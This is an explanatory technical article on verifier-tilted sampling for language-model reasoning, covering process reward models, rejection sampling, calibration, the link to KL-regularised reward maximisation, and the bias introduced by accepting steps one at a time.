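# Verifier-tilted sampling: generating reasoning chains by accepting and rejecting steps

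## Language models, verifiers and rejection sampling

Verifier-tilted sampling is a way of generating reasoning with a language model. A second model, the verifier, scores each step of a solution as the language model writes it, and the step is randomly kept or discarded, with the odds depending on its score. Researchers use the method mostly on mathematics and logic problems, where a solution takes several steps and one bad step can lead to a wrong answer. It is a form of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while a model answers a question instead of training the model further. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe two recent versions.

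The word "tilted" comes from statistics, where tilting a distribution means multiplying the probability of each outcome by a weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. Here the language model supplies the distribution, the verifier supplies the weights, and rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution.

### Chains and steps

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) after the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a longer span, so the model also defines a distribution over whole solutions. Let $x$ be a problem and let the chain $S = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ be a complete solution of $T$ steps. Write $p$ for the base model, the unmodified language model that proposes the steps. Then

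$$p(S \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any division of the text into steps. The steps before $s_t$ are its prefix. It is easy to draw a next step from $p$ by letting the model write until it reaches a boundary, but listing every possible next step is infeasible because each is free text that may run to dozens of tokens. Any practical method therefore has to work from samples.

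The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. Uscidda and colleagues prompt the model to reason step by step and cut at every double line break. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained their model to put each step on a new line. Fadeeva and colleagues use rules based on paragraph breaks, numbered lists and words such as "therefore" or "next", and keep each step between 10 and 2,048 tokens. Under those rules, one small language model for mathematics averaged 8.4 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 4.6 on the harder OlympiadBench. Coarser cuts give the verifier fewer, longer steps to score, and each is more likely to contain a mistake.

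### Outcome verifiers and process reward models

An outcome verifier scores a finished solution. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. This labelling requires only an answer key, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

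Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier for best-of-N selection, which samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. (Some authors, including Uscidda and colleagues, use "best-of-N" for a vote in which each answer is weighted by its score.) With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then began to fall, probably because a large enough sample includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The standard comparison is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer without using a verifier.

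A process reward model scores a partial solution after each step with a number between 0 and 1, the verifier score $r(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$. In an example from Uscidda and colleagues, the base model has to add 2, 5/3 and 1. Two attempts give 12/3 and score 0.11 and 0.06, while a third gives the correct sum, 14/3, and scores 0.95. Such scores can guide a solution before it is complete. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes, extends each with several candidate steps, and repeats until the solutions are finished.

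Lightman and colleagues found that training a verifier with feedback on each step helps even when it only has to choose among complete solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, selecting the best of 100 solutions gave 72.9% accuracy with their process reward model, 63.8% with an outcome verifier and 61.3% with majority voting. The two verifiers had quite different training sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. But process supervision also had a clear advantage in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions, using labels from a large process reward model instead of humans.

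### Two meanings of a process score

The literature uses "process reward model" for models that estimate two different things.

A verifier can score a step by its correctness, which Fadeeva and colleagues define as the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps are. Labelling steps for correctness requires reading them. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their labels stop at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because it is unclear what correctness means after a mistake, since a later step may follow logically from a false one. A strong language model can also label the steps. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4.1 find the first incorrect step in each training solution, then labelled every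 step before it 1 and the faulty step 0, and ignored the rest. In one experiment, Uscidda and colleagues skipped the training and asked a large general-purpose model whether a step was correct, using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

The other quantity is the future outcome, meaning the probability that the prefix will end in a correct answer if a given model completes it. (This is a case of what later sections call the value function.) Here nobody needs to read the steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took the solution up to a given step, had a "completer" model finish it $K$ times, and compared the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ with the known answer $a^*$. Two labels come out of this:

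$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*].$$

The soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step. Fadeeva and colleagues, who train one verifier of each kind on the same solutions, used ten and kept the soft label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes copying the label of the final answer onto every step, which takes less computation. This amounts to a soft label from a single completion, the rest of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues had done much the same, since their verifier made a prediction after every token, and they described it as a value function.

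Training is similar for both quantities. A common loss, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives for hard and soft labels alike, is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big].$$

For any given prefix and step, the loss is smallest when the score $r_t$ equals the average label, so what the score estimates depends on the type of label. With soft labels it approximates the completer's success rate, while with hard labels it approximates the probability that at least one of $K$ completions succeeds, which can be much higher. For example, if each completion has a 10% chance of succeeding, a hard label from eight completions is 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%.

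Correctness and future outcome often agree, but a correct step may not help solve the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues show a beam search on an olympiad problem, guided by step correctness alone, that kept writing out further terms of a sequence and never reached the argument that settles the problem. Nearly all the steps they print from it scored 1.000. An incorrect step can also lead to the right final answer if the completer recovers from it. *Athena* (2025) points out that strong completers can do this, while weak ones struggle even from correct steps. The label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step, and *SCAN* (2025) traces the noise in automatic labels to this dependence.

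Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much the choice of label matters by training verifiers on labels from three sources. They tested how well each verifier picked the best of eight solutions across seven benchmarks. They also used the ProcessBench benchmark to test whether each verifier could find the first wrong step in a solution or determine that there was none.

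| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. I would not read much into the best-of-8 column, where the top and bottom scores differ by one point and plain majority voting scored 66.2%.

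The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much firmer evidence that verifiers that learn from completions are poor at locating errors, even with three times the data.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the completions and the language-model judge gave the same location for the first error. Their first trial of this filter kept about 40% of the data. They later released a verifier trained on filtered data, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached an F1 of 73.5. Both Uscidda and colleagues and Fadeeva and colleagues use it as their main step verifier, so the scores in their experiments are best read as estimates of step correctness.

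Whether scores can be multiplied also depends on this distinction. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct. This works because each factor is conditional on the steps before it. Zhang and colleagues point out that future-outcome scores can't be combined this way, because they all estimate the probability of the same event. If four successive prefixes each have an even chance of success, the product of their scores is about 0.06, but the chance of success is still one half. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score for such verifiers.

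### Rejection sampling

Suppose one can draw outcomes $y$ from a distribution $p$, and each outcome has a weight $w(y)$ between 0 and 1. The aim is to draw from the reweighted distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,w(y').$$

Rejection sampling does this in a loop. It draws $y$ from $p$ and a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1. If $u < w(y)$, it accepts $y$ and stops; otherwise it discards $y$ and starts again. If some weights exceed 1, the method still works as long as the weights have a known upper bound, since one can divide them all by that bound.

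The proof takes a few lines. A single trial produces and accepts the outcome $y$ with probability $p(y)w(y)$. Summing over all outcomes, a trial accepts something with probability $Z$, the acceptance rate, and fails with probability $1-Z$. For $y$ to be the outcome accepted on trial $j$, the first $j-1$ trials must all fail. Adding up over $j$ gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (1-Z)^{j-1}\, p(y)\,w(y) = \frac{p(y)\,w(y)}{Z} = q(y).$$

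The same series gives the expected number of trials. Trial $j$ takes place only if the previous $j-1$ failed, which has probability $(1-Z)^{j-1}$, so the expected number is $\sum_{j \ge 1} (1-Z)^{j-1} = 1/Z$. This requires that $Z > 0$ and that the loop run until a sample passes, but a practical system with a trial limit may stop before then.

The method suits language models because it needs only a sample and that sample's weight. The loop never computes $Z$ or $q(y)$, and it does not need the value of $p(y)$. The proof holds for any kind of outcome, so an outcome can be a complete response or one piece of it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses rejection in both cases.

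A small case with three possible outcomes shows the arithmetic:

| Outcome | Probability $p$ | Weight $w$ | $p \times w$ | Target $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The acceptance rate is $Z = 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.40$, so an accepted sample takes 2.5 trials on average. In 100 trials, we expect to accept 6 of 60 As, 24 of 30 Bs and all 10 Cs. If a verifier lowers every score by the same factor, sampling takes more trials but the target stays the same, because the factor cancels in $q$. For example, halving every weight would double the average to 5 trials.

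Outcome C has the highest weight, but B is the most common result because $p$ also affects how often each outcome is returned. Best-of-N with N = 30 would instead return C about 96% of the time, because one C among the 30 samples is enough. As N grows, the influence of $p$ disappears.

Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence both measure how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For $p$ and $q$ in the example, it is 0.45, which comes from the event "A". The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $\log(q(y)/p(y))$ over outcomes $y$ drawn from $q$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.44 with natural logarithms. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the KL divergence to 0.53 but leaves the total variation distance the same.

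## The target distribution: the base model reweighted by a verifier

Rejection sampling needs a set of outcomes and a weight for each one. In step-by-step reasoning, the outcome can be a complete chain or only the next step, and each choice gives a different target distribution.

### Whole chains and single steps

The chain-level target reweights complete solutions. If chain $S$ has weight $\tau(S) \ge 0$, then

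$$q(S \mid x) = \frac{p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)}{Z_{\text{chain}}(x)}, \qquad Z_{\text{chain}}(x) = \sum_{S'} p(S' \mid x)\,\tau(S').$$

The sum covers every chain the model could write, so computing $Z_{\text{chain}}$ is infeasible, and each problem has its own value. Rohatgi and colleagues allow $\tau$ to be any non-negative function. If the output must obey strict rules, for example, $\tau$ can be 1 for outputs that obey them and 0 for the rest. For reasoning, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the step scores:

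$$\tau(S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the prefix before step $t$. This weight tends to fall with length. Four steps with a score of 0.95 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.60. That is reasonable if each step really has a 5% chance of being wrong. But if a verifier gives 0.95 even to flawless steps, the target favours short solutions for no good reason.

The step-level target, which Uscidda and colleagues use in LATTS, reweights only the next step:

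$$q_t(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\; f\big(r(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\big)}{Z(x, s_{<t})}.$$

The function $f$ turns a score into an acceptance probability. It never decreases as the score rises, with $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. The denominator is the average of $f(r)$ over steps sampled from the base model, which is the acceptance rate after this prefix.

Drawing each step from its step-level target produces a complete chain, but that chain is not, in general, a draw from the chain-level target, even when $\tau$ is the product of the same step weights. The next section explains why.

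### Conditioning on correctness

The chain-level target has a simple interpretation when the weight is the probability that the chain is correct. Let $c = 1$ mean that the chain is correct, and let $\tau(S) = \Pr(c=1 \mid x, S)$. Then

$$p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S) = \Pr(S \mid x)\,\Pr(c=1 \mid x, S) = \Pr(S, c=1 \mid x).$$

Summing over all chains gives $Z_{\text{chain}}(x) = \Pr(c=1 \mid x)$, and dividing by it gives

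$$q(S \mid x) = \frac{\Pr(S, c=1 \mid x)}{\Pr(c=1 \mid x)} = \Pr(S \mid x, c=1).$$

The target distribution is the base model's distribution over reasoning chains, conditioned on the chain being correct. It follows from Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the verifier as the likelihood. The normalising constant is the base model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, so if that chance is 2%, rejecting whole chains takes 50 attempts on average to produce a correct one.

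The same algebra works for a single step, but the event we condition on depends on the kind of verifier. With step-correctness scores and $f(z)=z$, the step-level target is the base model's distribution over next steps, given that the step is correct. With future-outcome scores, the condition is instead that the base model will go on to reach a correct answer.

A sample from the target can be wrong, even though the target is the base model "conditioned on being correct". A finished solution is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.7 reflects the verifier's uncertainty. If the verifier is calibrated, 70% of the chains with this score are correct, but the target reweights them all by the same factor, including the 30% that are wrong. Suppose a calibrated verifier gives half of the base model's chains a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The base model is then right 50% of the time. The target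 puts 90% of its probability on the first half, so a sample is right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%. For any calibrated verifier, the accuracy of a sample from the target is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mathbb{E}[r]$, where $r$ is the score of the whole chain and the averages are over the base model's chains.

If a verifier gave every chain the same score, equal to the base model's accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the target distribution would be the base model itself. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that a common measure of calibration can reward such a verifier.

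### What miscalibration changes

Best-of-N and beam search only rank candidates, so, as Park and colleagues point out, distorting the scores doesn't affect them if the order stays the same. Sampling is more sensitive because it uses the values themselves. Suppose two steps have true probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, but the verifier gives the square roots, 0.9 and 0.1. The ranking is unchanged, but the target favours the first step by 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. Overestimation often has a similar effect. If true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become scores of 0.95 and 0.8, the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and the target moves towards the base model.

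Park and colleagues measured calibration for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main verifier in both LATTS and Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency. They generated partial solutions with six language models, had the same model complete each one many times, and compared the share of correct answers with the verifier's score. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar scores. Most of the errors were overestimates. The calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on 500 problems from MATH, depending on the language model, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition.

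This gap arises partly because the verifier estimates step correctness, while the test measures future outcomes. The verifier also has no information about which model is writing the steps. These results therefore show that its scores are poor estimates of future success, but not how well it estimates step correctness.

Another of their experiments found a large difference between ranking and calibration. It used the verifier's scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. With a small Llama model on the MATH problems, the original scores overestimated the chance of success so much that the method drew about one solution per problem and reached 22.8% accuracy. The same verifier ranked solutions well enough to reach 47.6% when it chose among 64 of them. After the researchers retrained its output layer to predict success rates, the adaptive method reached 46.2% with 64% of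 the samples.

A verifier can also get the ranking wrong, and then the target may be worse than the base model. Fadeeva and colleagues give an example in which the question is whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes. Two of three sampled solutions answer yes, with scores of 0.001 and 0.074, and the third answers no, with a score of 0.416. A majority vote gives the right answer, but weighting by score puts 85% of the total on the wrong one. Neither of the two right answers rests on sound reasoning, so their low scores are defensible, but the verifier gave a much higher score to a third solution that was just as confused.

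### Raw scores, thresholds and powers

The function $f$ controls how strongly the verifier affects the target. The table compares several choices of $f$ for a base model that proposes only two steps, with equal probability and verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Weight | Step with score 0.9 | Step with score 0.1 | Odds under the target | Average trials per accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
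| Raw score | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 2 |
| Power, α = 5 | 0.59 | 0.00001 | 59,049 to 1 | 3.4 |
| Power, α = 20 | 0.12 | 10⁻²⁰ | about 10¹⁹ to 1 | 16.5 |
| Threshold, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | first step only | 2 |
| Threshold, δ = 0.99 | 0 | 0 | no target exists | never accepts |

Uscidda and colleagues call the variant that uses the raw score, $f(z) = z$, LATTS Tilted. It is the only choice in the table that keeps the Bayesian interpretation when the verifier is calibrated.

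A hard threshold, $f(z) = \mathbf{1}\{z \ge \delta\}$, gives LATTS Truncated. Here the acceptance rate is the probability that a proposed step passes, so

$$q_t(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{r \ge \delta\}}{\Pr(r \ge \delta \mid x, s_{<t})} = p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t},\, r \ge \delta).$$

The thresholded target is exactly the base model conditioned on passing the verifier, whether or not the scores are calibrated, but passing is not the same as being correct. With $\delta = 0.5$, the target treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, so the base model alone determines the odds between two passing steps. If no available step reaches the threshold, there is nothing to sample from. The raw-score rule is also a threshold rule, with a new random threshold for each candidate.

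Fadeeva and colleagues raise the chain weight to a power:

$$q_\alpha(S \mid x) \propto p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0.$$

Because $\tau$ is a product of step scores, raising it to the power $\alpha$ is the same as raising each score to that power. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the posterior for a calibrated verifier, and larger values concentrate the target on chains with high scores. The main experiments use $\alpha$ values of 1, 5, 10 and 20.

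When $\alpha$ is a whole number, we can think of the target as the base model conditioned on passing $\alpha$ independent checks, each passed with probability equal to the score. The checks are not really independent, because the formula counts a single verifier score $\alpha$ times, along with any error in it.

Even so, other targets can give higher accuracy than the Bayesian posterior. In the earlier example, where a calibrated verifier gives half of the chains 0.9 and half 0.1, a sample is right 82% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 89% with $\alpha = 2$. Accuracy approaches 90% as $\alpha$ grows, and a threshold of 0.5 also gives 90%. With calibrated scores, raising $\alpha$ never lowers the accuracy of a single sample, though it makes the samples less varied. This is not guaranteed with real verifiers, and a later section covers what happened when researchers varied $\alpha$ and $\delta$.

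The certainty of a score also matters when the target uses a threshold or power. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that a training label from a few completions is a noisy estimate. With the 16 completions they use, the label for a prefix with a true success rate of one half has a standard deviation of 0.125. Their verifier therefore predicts a distribution over the success rate instead of a single value. For the raw-score target, only the mean of that distribution matters. With a power of 2, the weight depends on whether one averages before or after squaring. If the success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, squaring the mean of 0.5 gives 0.25, while averaging the two squares gives 0.41.

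### The link to reward maximisation

The same family of distributions comes up in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. The training increases a reward $R(S)$ while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. For a distribution $\pi$ over chains and a penalty strength $\beta > 0$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}[R(S)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

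where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $p$. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$q_R(S) = \frac{p(S)\,e^{R(S)/\beta}}{Z_R}, \qquad Z_R = \sum_{S} p(S)\,e^{R(S)/\beta}.$$

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(S)}{p(S)\,e^{R(S)/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z_R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q_R).$$

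The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = q_R$. The optimum is therefore the base model times $\exp(R/\beta)$, rescaled. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it and traces the result to earlier work that treats control as inference. The last line also shows that an imperfect sampler, which draws from some other distribution, falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times that distribution's KL divergence from $q_R$.

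Uscidda and colleagues use this result to interpret LATTS. Their equation 4 states that the step-level target maximises the expected value of $f(r)$ minus the KL divergence from the base model. This cannot be right as written, because with $\beta = 1$ the objective is maximised by $p \times \exp(f(r))$, whereas the target is $p \times f(r)$. For the two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, weighting by the raw score favours the first by 9 to 1, while weighting by $\exp(r)$ favours it by only 2.2 to 1. If both steps are equally likely under the base model, the objective is 0.58 at the true optimum, 0.50 for the unmodified base model and 0.45 for the tilted target, so the supposedly optimal target does worse than the base model.

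Changing $\beta$ does not make the claim true. With $\beta = 0.364$, the exponential weight gives the same odds as the raw scores, 9 to 1, for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. But for scores of 0.9 and 0.5, it gives 3 to 1, while the raw scores give 1.8 to 1. The odds differ because exponential weighting depends on the difference between two scores, while raw weighting depends on their ratio.

The equation does hold if the reward is $\log f(r)$, because $\exp(\log f(r)) = f(r)$. For the raw score, the reward is $\log r$, which falls without limit as the score approaches zero. For a threshold, the reward is zero for a step that passes and minus infinity for one that fails. The target is then the distribution closest to the base model among those that never produce a failing step. Under the published equation, failing steps would keep 27% of the probability if half of the base model's proposals failed.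 For the power weight, the reward is $\alpha \log r$, which is the same as using $\log r$ with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty for leaving the base model.

The logarithm also fits the Bayesian reading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a KL penalty as an approximate Bayesian update in which the reward specifies the log likelihood. If the likelihood of "correct" is $r$, the reward is therefore $\log r$. The mistake affects only the interpretation of LATTS, since its acceptance rule uses $f(r)$ directly and never computes the objective.

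### Where the idea came from

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, applied Bayes' rule to text one token at a time. To generate text with some attribute $a$, such as a formal style, they trained a small model to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have it. They then used

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{prefix}, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid \text{prefix and next token}) \; P(\text{next token} \mid \text{prefix}).$$

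Since a model has a fixed list of tokens, Yang and Klein could rescale the probabilities directly, without rejection. To save computation, they considered only the 200 most likely tokens. One test was to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. The method succeeded 44% of the time, and the unguided model never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time. Yang and Klein also noted that multiplying the predictor's outputs by a constant could strengthen the control, but they chose not to do this because it departs from Bayes' rule. The power $\alpha$ in Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency departs from the rule in a similar way.

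Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training with a KL penalty, as is done for chatbots, approximates a Bayesian posterior. They also argued that rejection sampling and other methods that act during generation can approximate the same kind of target.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) defined the target over complete sequences and listed a verifier's prediction of correctness as one possible weight. They also trained "twist functions" to estimate the expected final weight of a partial sequence (the value function in later sections). In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) used the same target for reasoning, with the base model as the prior over solutions.

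### Why draw a sample instead of taking the best chain

If the only goal were the right answer to a mathematics problem and the verifier were perfect, there would be little reason to sample from a distribution. Every chain with the highest score would be correct, so it would be enough to search for one.

With an imperfect verifier, sampling limits the damage from overrated chains, because a chain needs both a high score and reasonable probability under the base model to be a likely sample. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that its method for sampling from a reward-tilted distribution consistently outperformed best-of-N selection with imperfect reward models. But *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a variant of best-of-N that closely approximates the tilted distribution if the rewards are uniformly distributed. This variant draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution.

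Another reason is that many chains can lead to the same answer. Suppose ten chains reach answer A, each with a base-model probability of 0.09 and a score of 0.8, and one chain reaches answer B with a probability of 0.10 and a score of 0.95. The chain for B has the highest score and the highest probability under the target, so any method that returns only the best chain would return B. But A has 88% of the target's probability, so a vote among independent samples from the target would usually choose A.

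Maximising reward also discards variety, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain that a model that maximises reward with no penalty puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, or on several if they tie. They argue that a full distribution is useful even in tasks such as translation, where one may want only the single best output, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

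Treating the problem as sampling also separates two kinds of failure. The target can be wrong because the verifier's scores are misleading, or the method can approximate a good target badly. The dictionary example is the first kind, so a more accurate sampler would return the wrong answer more reliably. Korbak, Perez and Buckley regard this separation as the main advantage of the Bayesian view.

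## Why accepting steps one at a time is cheap but can be biased

LATTS runs the rejection loop once for each step. If the loop can run without a limit, each step is an exact draw from its step-level target. Uscidda and colleagues guarantee this only for single steps. The distribution of finished chains can still be far from the chain-level target, even if every score is correct.

### The extra factor

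Multiplying the step-level targets together gives the distribution of the finished chain. With the raw score as the acceptance probability, it is

$$q_{\text{step}}(S \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\, r(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{Z(x, s_{<t})} = \frac{p(S \mid x)\,\tau(S)}{\prod_{t} Z(x, s_{<t})},$$

where $\tau(S)$ is the product of the step scores. The chain-level target has the same numerator, but its denominator $Z_{\text{chain}}(x)$ is the same for every chain. The ratio of the two distributions is therefore

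$$\frac{q_{\text{step}}(S \mid x)}{q(S \mid x)} = \frac{Z_{\text{chain}}(x)}{\prod_{t} Z(x, s_{<t})}.$$

If the product of acceptance rates were equal for all chains, this ratio would be 1 and step-by-step acceptance would be exact. But some prefixes lead into difficult calculations, where the verifier rejects most proposals and $Z$ is small. Dividing by a small $Z$ raises the probability of every chain that passes through such a prefix. Step-by-step acceptance therefore gives too much weight to prefixes whose continuations mostly fail.

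The factor $1/Z$ is also the average number of trials per accepted step, so the excess weight of a chain is proportional to the product of the average trial counts along it. Uscidda and colleagues define the "local difficulty" of a step as $1 - Z$ and present the extra trials at difficult steps as the method's main advantage, because they direct more computation to those steps. These extra trials also cause the bias, because the method keeps the prefix after a failed step and resamples until a step is accepted, whereas whole-chain rejection discards the prefix along with the failed continuation.

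### A two-step example

Suppose a solution has two steps and the base model is equally likely to start with A or B. The verifier scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.6. After either start, one good second step scores 1 and all others score 0. The base model writes the good step with probability 0.1 after A and 0.8 after B. A could be a sound opening that leads to hard algebra, and B could be a riskier shortcut that is easy to finish.

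With step-by-step acceptance, a proposed first step is accepted with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$, so the chain starts with A with probability $0.45/0.75$, or 60%. The second step can't change this, because the sampler redraws that step until the good one appears.

Whole-chain rejection gives a very different result. Out of 1,000 proposed chains, we expect the following:

| | Start with A | Start with B |
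|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 500 | 500 |
| Contain the good second step | 50 | 400 |
| Accepted | 45 | 240 |

Only 45 of the 285 accepted chains (15.8%) start with A. The factor $1/Z$ accounts for the whole difference. It is 10 after A and 1.25 after B, so step-by-step acceptance makes the odds of A eight times too high.

This bias does not always lower accuracy. Suppose the first-step scores are calibrated, so A is correct 90% of the time and B 60%. Step-by-step acceptance then produces a correct chain 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the chain-level target. The target's figure is lower because the target resembles the base model's successful chains, few of which start with A.

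But that advantage depends on a verifier that never accepts a bad second step. If bad second steps scored 0.05 instead of 0, the two methods would be almost equal, at 61% and 60%. With a score of 0.1, the biased method would be worse, at 52% compared with 56%. Nine in ten proposals after A are bad, so repeated trials give the verifier many chances to accept one by mistake.

### Weighting steps by their value

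To remove the bias, the weight of a step has to reflect what is likely to follow it. The value function does this. It is the average final weight of a chain when the base model completes the prefix:

$$V^*(x, s_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\big[\tau(S) \mid x, s_{\le t}\big].$$

Here $s_{\le t}$ is the prefix up to and including step $t$. The value is $\tau(S)$ for a complete chain and $Z_{\text{chain}}(x)$ before the first step.

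The exact next-step rule follows from adding up the target's probability over all chains that share a prefix. For the prefix $s_{\le t}$, the total is

$$\frac{p(s_{\le t} \mid x)\, V^*(x, s_{\le t})}{Z_{\text{chain}}(x)}.$$

Dividing this by the same total for the shorter prefix $s_{<t}$ gives the probability of the next step under the target:

$$q(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\, \frac{V^*(x, s_{\le t})}{V^*(x, s_{<t})}.$$

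Rohatgi and colleagues use this rule as the ideal form of step-by-step rejection. The denominator is the average of $V^*$ over the steps that the base model might write next, so it has the same role as $Z$ did before. Unlike $Z$, these denominators cancel when we multiply the rule along a chain. The denominator at each step cancels the numerator at the previous step, and only $\tau(S)/Z_{\text{chain}}(x)$ remains.

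In the example, A has a value of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and B has a value of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Accepting first steps in proportion to these values gives A the correct probability of $0.09/0.57$, or 15.8%.

Only the ratios between values matter, so we can also divide both values by 0.48 and accept every B and about 19% of As. The exact method then needs 4.3 step proposals per chain on average, while the biased loop needs 7.8. The exact method needs fewer here because it seldom has to finish a chain that starts with A, which takes ten proposals. The rescaling requires knowing the largest value in advance.

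Fadeeva and colleagues write the rule in an equivalent form. Since $\tau$ is a product of step scores, $V^*$ splits into the scores of the earlier steps, the score of the new step and the expected product of the later scores. The earlier scores are the same for every candidate, so they cancel:

$$q(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\; r(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\; Q(x, s_{\le t}), \qquad Q(x, s_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\prod_{u>t} r(s_u \mid x, s_{<u})\Big].$$

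The weight of a step is thus its own score times $Q$, the expected future score. Step scores alone give the right weights only if $Q$ is the same for every candidate. A step that restates the problem or lists its constraints can be correct and still have a low $Q$, because the hard part remains.

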